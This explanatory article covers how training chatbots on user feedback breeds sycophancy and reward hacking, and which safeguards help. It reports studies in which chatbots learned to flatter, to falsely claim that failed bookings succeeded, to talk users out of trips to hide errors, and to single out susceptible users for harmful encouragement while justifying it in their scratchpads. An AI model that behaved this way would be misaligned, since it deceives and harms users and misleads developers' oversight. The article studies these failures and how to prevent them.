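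In the re-roll example, people would compare the vague answers that took over after training with the full answers from before. The correction would lower the score of the vague answers and leave most other scores alone. It would be based on answers the optimiser actually found, whereas the completeness term was based on the developer's guess about what was missing. If the chatbot then switched to recipes with hidden cashews, people could catch this in the next round of comparisons, provided they noticed the cashews.

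Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on benchmark tasks known for reward hacking, none of which involved chat. It matched or beat every alternative, including a learned correction without their targeted comparisons, and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But the experiments simulated people's preferences using a formula based on the true reward, so the preferences reflected the true goal despite some noise. Real users are less reliable judges, and if they prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the correction will lower the honest answer's score.

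## Flattery and manipulation as ways to earn good feedback

Training on user feedback can go wrong even when the reward records users' reactions perfectly, because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. A correction learned from their preferences can be no better than those preferences. In most of the failures so far, by contrast, the reward didn't match what users thought of an answer, for example when a filter discarded broken tool calls or a classifier attributed the thumbs-up for a whole conversation to a compliment.

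Suppose Petra's guest cancels an hour before dinner. Petra drafts an angry message and asks the chatbot whether she is right to send it. The chatbot says she has every reason to be furious and sharpens the wording. She writes "perfect" and sends the message, and by the next morning she has lost a friend. The log contains her quick, happy reply and no re-roll, but not her later regret, so nearly any reward built from it would favour the answer.

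Suppose Petra asks a chatbot to email a caterer about a nut allergy before a dinner. The email fails to send, but the chatbot tells her it has gone, and she thanks it. Her thanks are sincere, but they are based on the chatbot's false report. If it had admitted the failure, she might have sent an irritated reply.

Williams and colleagues list several reasons why user feedback can encourage harm, including that people can be short-sighted, have incomplete knowledge and like validation, and that some users deliberately reward harmful answers. More feedback of the same kind can't correct for any of these, just as it can't correct for re-rolls made out of curiosity.

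### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

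The first of OpenAI's two published explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

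The second account, published on 2 May, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

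Changes to a reward that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. In an invented example, the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If one change makes the thumbs-up prediction 20% of the total reward, the honest answer still wins by 0.58 to 0.50. If a second change of the same size raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.56. The ranking flips when the share passes one third, so a developer who tested each change alone would miss the problem.

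OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues but no release test that measured sycophancy, so it had only a few testers' unease to weigh against the good results. It released the model because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

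A thumbs rating is explicit feedback, so the case bears on implicit feedback only by analogy, though the analogy seems fairly close. Someone who enjoys being flattered is probably also more likely to reply cheerfully and come back, and less likely to re-roll. OpenAI's A/B tests look at patterns of use as well as ratings, and OpenAI doesn't report that the tests gave any warning. But only some users vote, and those who find flattery tiresome may just leave, which implicit feedback would detect and thumbs ratings would miss.

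### Whether people rate flattering answers higher

OpenAI published no ratings for the update, so the evidence on how much people like flattery comes from experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes three, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a version that tended to endorse what they had done, about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and half got a version that didn't. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum.

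The flattering replies changed how participants saw the conflict:

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying how human the reply sounded | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, varying whether it seemed to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, covers two of the three experiments and reports that flattering replies scored 9% higher for quality in both, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore give higher scores to the replies that left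 people less willing to apologise.

The preference for the chatbot that endorses people is modest. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions immediately after one exchange, and didn't follow them to see whether they apologised or returned to the chatbot. They also compared a chatbot that endorses people with one built not to, which is a bigger contrast than a developer usually faces between two candidate answers.

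Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added the comparison with an ordinary chatbot. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions: none, to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree with the user even at the cost of accuracy. They first measured how often each version agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often it gave correct answers when a user kept pushing a wrong one. These are the results for three of the versions:

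| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree with the user | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss contested policies such as a four-day working week or to get comments on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly above the ordinary chatbot, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

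Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed a small preference for extra flattery. Participants may also have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy, since they mostly discussed opinions and had little chance to see the chatbot get a fact right. Still, the results suggest that a commercial chatbot may already be about as agreeable as people want, and that user ratings would mainly penalise attempts to make it more candid.

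People can also find flattery excessive. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to hyper-sycophantic. Participants generally found replies warmer as they became more supportive, up to the middle level, which affirmed the user but kept some balance. In most conditions, perceived warmth fell beyond that level, and participants recognised the most flattering replies as sycophantic.

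A chatbot that maximised real approval would probably settle on mild validation, which users are less likely to notice than gushing praise. One trained on a learned reward might flatter more. If the log contains no gushing replies, the reward model may extend the trend of approval rising with flattery and score such replies higher still, as a classifier could with answers longer than any it had seen.

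### How training amplifies a small preference

A 9% difference in ratings may seem too small to change a chatbot much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes sycophancy more common. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the InstructGPT recipe of training against a reward model.) They consider messages that reveal a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot agrees before training. Let *k* be the optimisation pressure, which is 1 divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If training reaches its optimum, the chance of agreement changes by

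change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where *m₁* is the average of exp(k × reward) over the agreeing answers, *m₀* is the same average over the correcting ones, and *Z* is the average over all answers. As long as the chatbot sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, every other term is positive, so agreement rises exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*.

Suppose that the chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and that the reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. This is how often it agrees afterwards:

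| Optimisation pressure *k* | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 65% |

The reward favours agreement equally in every row, but stronger training makes the chatbot agree more often. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the chatbot almost never agrees with the user's false belief, so training has the least effect on questions where the chatbot is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks.

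Any preference for agreement in the reward model comes from the comparisons used to train it. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create a gap in reward between the two kinds of answer. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, log(P / (1 − P)), and average them. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, a positive average means that light optimisation will increase agreement.

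Even when raters usually prefer agreement, light training can make a chatbot agree less often, while stronger training makes it agree more. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The log-odds are +0.41 and −4.60, and their average is about −0.09, so light training makes the chatbot agree slightly less often. If these log-odds are the rewards for agreeing and the reward for correcting is 0, then at *k* = 1 the agreeing answers have an average weight of 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.35, compared with 1 for the correcting ones. A chatbot that agreed 20% of the time now agrees about 25% of the time, because the absurd answers have become too rare to offset the increase in the other agreeing answers.

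Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the message and judges the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, while independent raters would hold that belief less often. They didn't test this conjecture, but if it is right, it counts heavily against training on user feedback, where the person who reacts is always the person who wrote the message.

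They did test the earlier steps on factual questions. To each question they added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the chatbot's first answer, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the rest. The theory predicts this, but the test is not demanding, because choosing the highest-scoring answers will naturally favour agreement where agreement scores higher. More importantly, the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Preference training therefore doesn't make a chatbot more sycophantic on every question, and its effect on a product depends on which questions users ask.

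The theory also gives the smallest repair that would stop training from increasing agreement. The developer subtracts a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief:

penalty = log(m₁ / m₀) / k, or 0 if this is negative

In the example with *k* = 2, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the gap between the two rewards, and the chatbot stays at 20%, no less sycophantic than before training. Shapira and colleagues didn't try this fix on a chatbot. It needs a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and they warn that training against such a detector may exploit its mistakes. A user's stance is often only implied, so the detector may confuse a neutral answer with a gentle endorsement.

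### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot directly on user feedback to see what it would learn. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate the answers. They trained with repeated rounds of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from good and bad labels. Let *ℓ* be the log of the trained model's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, and let *z* be the average of *ℓ* over the trained model's own answers, which is the KL divergence. Leaving out constants, the loss is

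answer with a good label: 1 − σ(ℓ − z)

answer with a bad label: 1 − σ(z − ℓ)

Lowering this loss makes well-received answers more likely and badly received ones less likely. In each round, the current chatbot talked to simulated users, the team labelled conversations that had drawn especially good or bad feedback, and KTO produced the next version. Training continued until user satisfaction stopped rising.

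The conversations covered four settings. The users' reactions rewarded these behaviours:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, but the tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
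| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model almost always behaved well, with some exceptions in the advice setting. KTO only raises the probability of answers the chatbot happens to write, so the team was surprised that harmful answers became dominant within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

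In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. In the therapy setting, the team then made most users prefer honest advice and gave a small share a background suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

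A small calculation shows why the sensible majority didn't prevent this. Suppose that 98% of users give honest advice +1 and encouragement −1, while the other 2% give honest advice −0.5 and encouragement +1:

| What the chatbot does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.97 |
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 1.00 |

If the chatbot couldn't tell susceptible users from the majority, it would earn the most reward by being honest with everyone. Because it can, it earns slightly more by targeting the susceptible users, and the majority's feedback doesn't discourage this. Williams and colleagues found that this happened even when they didn't describe these users as gullible, and they expect that any detectable difference would be enough. Paid raters are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about them, whereas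 it can learn a great deal about users from their messages and any stored memories.

### Tests and filters that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Even when all the users had rewarded harm, the scores often hardly changed. When 2% of users had, the scores were the same as the original model's. The benchmarks consist of general questions, and the harmful behaviour appears only in conversations that resemble those with susceptible users. A developer could find it by inspecting answers to the training conversations, but outside testers don't normally have those conversations.

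The team then tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on the chatbot's behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve benchmark scores, so a developer could mistake what was mostly better test performance for greater safety.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a general instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations in the data as bad examples. These methods often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and combining the stricter scale with the bad examples gave less than the sum of their separate benefits.

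In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is arguably worse for the developer, because a traveller will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never suspect that the chatbot talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

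The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, the language model often missed subtle manipulation. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful answers. The chatbot had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter accepted, and it went further in the direction that users had rewarded. Filtering out bad answers may therefore not be enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable ones.

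The chatbot's written reasoning gave little warning either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looked for stated bad intentions would have missed nearly all of these cases.

### Whether simulated users are realistic

One objection is that a language model playing a gullible patient behaves as the researchers instructed it to, so the experiment may show only that training finds whatever reward the researchers put there. Williams and colleagues accept that their feedback doesn't represent users in general, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They reply that the targeting result makes this less important, because if a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, training can learn to find them, however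 sensible everyone else is. They also argue that repeating the experiment with real people would be very costly and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful.

The reply answers the objection that most people aren't like this well, but it is weaker on how consistent the minority's feedback would be. The simulated patients reliably rewarded encouragement, while real ones may change their minds or not react at all. Except in the runs with safety data and filters, the experiment also used user feedback as the only reward, whereas commercial developers combine it with other signals. OpenAI's account suggests that its primary reward had some protective effect. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

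In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without reading them directly. They looked for cases where the chatbot might lead users to false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions, such as by scripting messages to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

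They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't prove that the risky behaviour earned the approval, because a rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. But a minority of real users appear to approve of the kind of conversation that Williams and colleagues simulated.

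The same team tested whether a reward model would encourage these answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and picked answers by best-of-N using a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection had little effect on how common the risky answers were. A reward with broader aims was therefore less biased than raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't push the chatbot away from risky answers.

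### When real users keep the reward honest

Cursor argued for live training on the grounds that real users are "less forgiving" than a simulated test, so each reward hack becomes something like a bug report. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study offer a partial test of this argument outside programming. Thumbs-up rates were well below average where users had apparently acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the chatbot had drafted, and wrote afterwards that they "regretted it instantly". These users behaved as Jackson and colleagues expect, and their ratings would push training in the right direction.

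Thumbs-up rates were above average in conversations where users had apparently adopted a false belief. In a group of about 50 such cases, people came to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs, and most still held them when the conversation ended. Since they had no complaint, training on their ratings would teach the chatbot to repeat what it did.

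Real users therefore correct a chatbot when they notice the harm, mind it, and react in time for their reaction to be used as feedback. Programmers often meet these conditions, because code fails visibly and Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour. Petra meets them if the recipe lists the walnuts, but not if the email to the caterer silently fails. Cheng and colleagues' participants felt more certain that they were right, so they had no reason to mark the chatbot down. Waiting longer for feedback would capture some regrets, such as Petra's angry message, but not the errors that people never discover. Rewarding long conversations could make the problem worse, since people who feel understood have a reason to keep talking.

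The GPT-4o case supports part of Cursor's argument, because real use exposed the flattery quickly. OpenAI says that early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear by the Sunday after release. But people at OpenAI had to interpret this evidence and decide to act against the ratings that had justified the release. An automatic loop that trained on those ratings every few hours would probably have treated the flattery as an improvement and reinforced it.

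## Safeguards and what they have achieved

OpenAI overruled the users' ratings only after it had released the GPT-4o update. Developers can add safeguards earlier by correcting the labels, limiting the reward, restraining the optimiser or adding release checks. They can also change the training objective or keep user reactions out of training altogether.

### Correcting the labels

A classifier can score well just by recognising the task, as in the earlier example where 90% of the labels in romantic role-play were positive. To prevent this, the developer can weight the labels so that good and bad ones count equally within each task:

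weight of a positive label = 0.5 / (share of positive labels in that task)

weight of a negative label = 0.5 / (share of negative labels in that task)

A positive role-play label then counts 0.56 and a negative one counts 5. The classifier can no longer do better by recognising the task, so it has to learn what distinguishes good role-play from bad. But if a user leaves because their train has arrived, the mistaken negative label now counts nine times as much as a careless thumbs-up. The weights also remove any real difference in quality between the tasks.

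Nie and colleagues sample Meta's traffic so that languages, regions and users' purposes match either real use or a chosen target, and they limit any one character to 3% of the sample. Choosing the prompts with the lowest average reward, a common way to find difficult ones, over-represented role-play and romance fourfold, because long conversations get lower scores whatever the quality of the replies. The team now chooses prompts for which the scores of several replies vary most.

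Later events can correct a misleading first reaction. Cursor checks whether an edit stays in the codebase, and a travel assistant could check whether the booking exists. But most conversations have no outcome that a company can record, and when there is one, waiting for it makes the data older.

Developers can also discard reactions that the answer probably didn't cause, such as a thumbs-up after a goodbye. A discard rule is safe only if the chatbot can't trigger it, as Composer's broken tool calls show. If the developer ignored every reaction to a goodbye, a chatbot that was about to fail could get a higher reward by saying goodbye early.

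The best evidence that correcting labels works comes from Peng and colleagues, who restored their reward models' preference for refusing dangerous requests by correcting 0.3% of the labels. They knew which user reactions to distrust because safety researchers had already studied such refusals, but nobody has listed the many ordinary ways users misjudge answers.

### Limiting what user behaviour can earn

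Meta and OpenAI both describe a main reward that doesn't come from ordinary users' reactions, with user signals as a smaller addition. A developer can make this limit explicit by capping the user term:

reward = preference score + max(−c, min(c, behaviour score))

If the behaviour score is limited to between −c and c, it can change the gap between two answers by at most 2c. Once the score reaches the cap, more flattery does not raise it. For example, if the preference model gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, then with c = 0.05 the flattering answer can gain at most 0.1 on the honest one. It still scores lower, however much users enjoy it.

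The cap protects users only where the preference model gives two answers clearly different scores. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.49, users' reactions determine which answer gets the higher reward. If the model scores flattering answers higher, the cap does not correct this. Developers therefore still need to keep the main reward accurate and up to date, which costs most of the money they hoped to save by using implicit feedback.

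### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Any single reward model could be badly wrong about an unfamiliar answer, but several models trained separately may give that answer different scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores from such a group, called an ensemble: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

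Suppose that five reward models score two answers to Petra's request for dinners. One has the usual 200 words, and the other has 600 words and is unlike anything in the log. With λ = 0.5, the invented scores combine like this:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 600 words | 1, 1, 6, 1, 2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

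The average favours the long answer because one model greatly overrates it, while the two more cautious rules favour the ordinary answer.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and ensembles of five smaller ones learned from its choices. In half of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-N and up to 12,500 answers per message, ensembles finished about 30% above the average single reward model with clean labels and about 75% above it with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average still over-optimised on noisy labels.

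In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the chatbot considerably worse.

These are good results, but as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the model that supplied the labels also judged the outcome. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained most of their reward models on human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models from different copies each chose the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

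Ensembles whose reward models started from different pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members all started from the same one, and both beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues had used the weaker kind. Even the better ensembles didn't remove faults that all their members shared. Chatbots tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

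Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding more models eventually stops helping. Suppose that each of *J* reward models has errors with variance σ², and that ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five models reduces the variance to 20% of σ². If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 60%, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 50.5%, slightly worse than the 50% from two independent models.

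Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates flattery by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if flattery were better. Classifiers trained on one company's log are probably close to this situation, because they all learn that users give compliments a thumbs-up. The penalty for disagreement would then be near zero, and the flattering answer would still score higher.

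Finding an error shared by the whole ensemble takes an outside measure of quality, but Afrin and Shihab show that noise in that measure looks just like a shared error. Their solution is to use two measures with unrelated errors, ideally from different sources, such as an exact check and a separate judge. For Petra's dinners, these could be an ingredient database and a dietitian, but few conversations have even one such measure.

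An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) fits this theory. A model learned school maths using an ensemble of evaluators, which gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with the single evaluator. Ensembles also take more computation to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes. They protect a chatbot against the peculiarities of one reward model, but they do very little about the preferences of the users who supplied the data.

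### Restraining the optimiser

A KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward itself. Eisenstein and colleagues add that developers want the chatbot to move away from the reference model when they can be confident that doing so improves it, so a penalty works best alongside a better reward.

Early stopping has a similar effect. In the maths experiment, a developer who stopped at peak accuracy would have kept the improvement and avoided the decline. But the reward was still rising at that point, so the developer could have found the peak only by using the answer key, which doesn't exist for conversations about dinner or a quarrel with a friend.

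Another safeguard is to use the signal only to choose among candidate answers, as Meta does. This strictly limits how much more often a bad answer can appear, which reinforcement learning does not. If a chatbot gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, choosing the best of eight can raise its frequency to at most eight in 10,000, because the answer must be among the candidates to be chosen.

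However, the limit applies to only one round of selection. At Meta, the selected answers help to train the next version, which may then write the same bad answer more often. If each version copied the selected answers perfectly, the limit would be 8 × 8 = 64 times the original frequency after two rounds and more than 32,000 times after five. In theory, a rare fault could then become the usual answer within five releases. Mixing in other training data slows this down, and a developer who inspects each version may notice the change.

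The evidence for selection over direct training is mostly indirect. Nie and colleagues haven't published a comparison of two chatbots that differ only in how they use the user signals. They still use reinforcement learning with the annotators' preference model, and they say that how to use user signals in reinforcement learning is an open question.

### Checks around the release

Meta tracks simple properties of replies that it calls artifact features, such as whether a reply contains "I feel like" or how many emojis it has. The team compares these features in the replies that annotators preferred and rejected, and in the replies that its selection process accepted and discarded. If preferred replies average 0.9 emojis and rejected ones 0.4, for example, a reward model trained on these pairs will probably learn to favour emojis. The comparison lets the developer correct the data before the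 chatbot changes.

Average reply length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over the 15 versions. Emoji use was harder to control. Meta dealt with the spike in versions 11 and 12, but the share of replies with emojis was still 238.5% higher in version 15 than in version 1.

People also have to decide whether a tracked change is good. Between versions 1 and 15, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, the share that Meta classed as cooperative rose from under 60% to over 80%, and preachy replies became less common. Nie and colleagues count all three as improvements, and they may be right, since the chatbot also refused fewer harmless requests. But a chatbot that was becoming more flattering would probably show the same changes, and none of the metrics that the team lists as most significant measures unwarranted agreement.

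Developers can also keep a reward model out of training and use it only to evaluate the trained chatbot. Meta trains its chatbot against a model that scores one reply at a time, then evaluates it with that model and another that compares two replies. Both reward models started from the same Llama weights and learned from the annotators' preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrated the same answers, so the second model is probably a less independent check than it looks.

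Noisy test labels can hide a real improvement in a reward model, and presumably a real decline too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of reply pairs. When they tested against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, training the reward model raised its accuracy only from 59.01% to 59.02%. When they used only pairs on which all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Lamparth and colleagues say developers should test any repair to a reward on at least two different starting chatbots.

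A staged rollout, in which a few users get the new model first, limits how many people a bad release can affect, but only if the developer would stop the release because of something it measures at that stage. The first users' reactions to the GPT-4o update gave OpenAI no reason to stop.

A rollback like OpenAI's can't undo what people did on the flattering model's advice. It also leaves that model's conversations, and the users' approval of them, in the log. If the developer trains the next version on this data, some of the flattery may return.

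### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with things such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer new models to volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of each update. These promises were in addition to the sycophancy tests and the heavier weight for long-term satisfaction.

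There is some evidence that OpenAI acted on this. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5, released later that year, OpenAI claims significant advances in minimising sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers an update of 3 October that changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and says it cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI also created new sets of safety tests with the update, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

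These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the 65–80% figure concerns distress, which overlaps with flattery but isn't the same. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* described an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This suggests that tests of a model's behaviour can now stop it, although OpenAI introduced this one alongside protections against cyberattacks. It is less clear whether a model that users loved would fail a release test for flattering them, which would be the direct test of the promises made after April 2025. It is also less clear how OpenAI now weighs long-term satisfaction against an immediate thumbs-up.

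### Asking after the consequences are known

The release checks do not change the training goal. A developer could instead ask users to rate advice later, once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate an answer straight away are predicting how things will go, and that the chatbot's claims influence the prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes.

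In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. Another language model, which doesn't see the chatbot's answer, then simulates the outcome, and the simulated user rates the chatbot after seeing that outcome. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it more favourable by exaggerating, so it has no incentive to exaggerate.

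The main experiment used an online shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues defined the customer's true benefit as follows:

- buying nothing: 0
- buying a product that lacks the required feature: −1
- buying a suitable product: the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid

A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when a suitable one costs $800 gets a true benefit of 0.8. When a small Llama model was trained on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while true benefit fell below zero. One such model told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true benefit both rose.

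The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
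| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by their first ratings would find almost no difference and might even choose the worse one, but their second ratings and regret rates differ widely. This is the strongest evidence for any of the safeguards here, because real people took part and Liang and colleagues could calculate how good each decision was.

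The benefit may not carry over fully to other conversations. On a general test of sycophancy, training in the shop slightly reduced the share of sycophantic answers, from 68.5% for the original model to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%. In the shop, a product either has the feature or lacks it, and the customer finds out at once. By contrast, Petra's angry message lost her a friend the next day, and a simulation would have to predict that. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for long, complicated situations.

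Hindsight ratings also depend on people learning how their decisions turned out. Participants who bought nothing got no new information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could still earn a high second rating.

A developer could also ask real users a few days later how things turned out, for example whether the caterer received the email. But this is explicit feedback, which few users give, and the most disappointed users may have left by then. The developer could instead measure how many users come back, but that takes weeks, gives one number for a whole version of the model, and counts a user who has become dependent on the chatbot as a success.

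### Using reactions only to find failures

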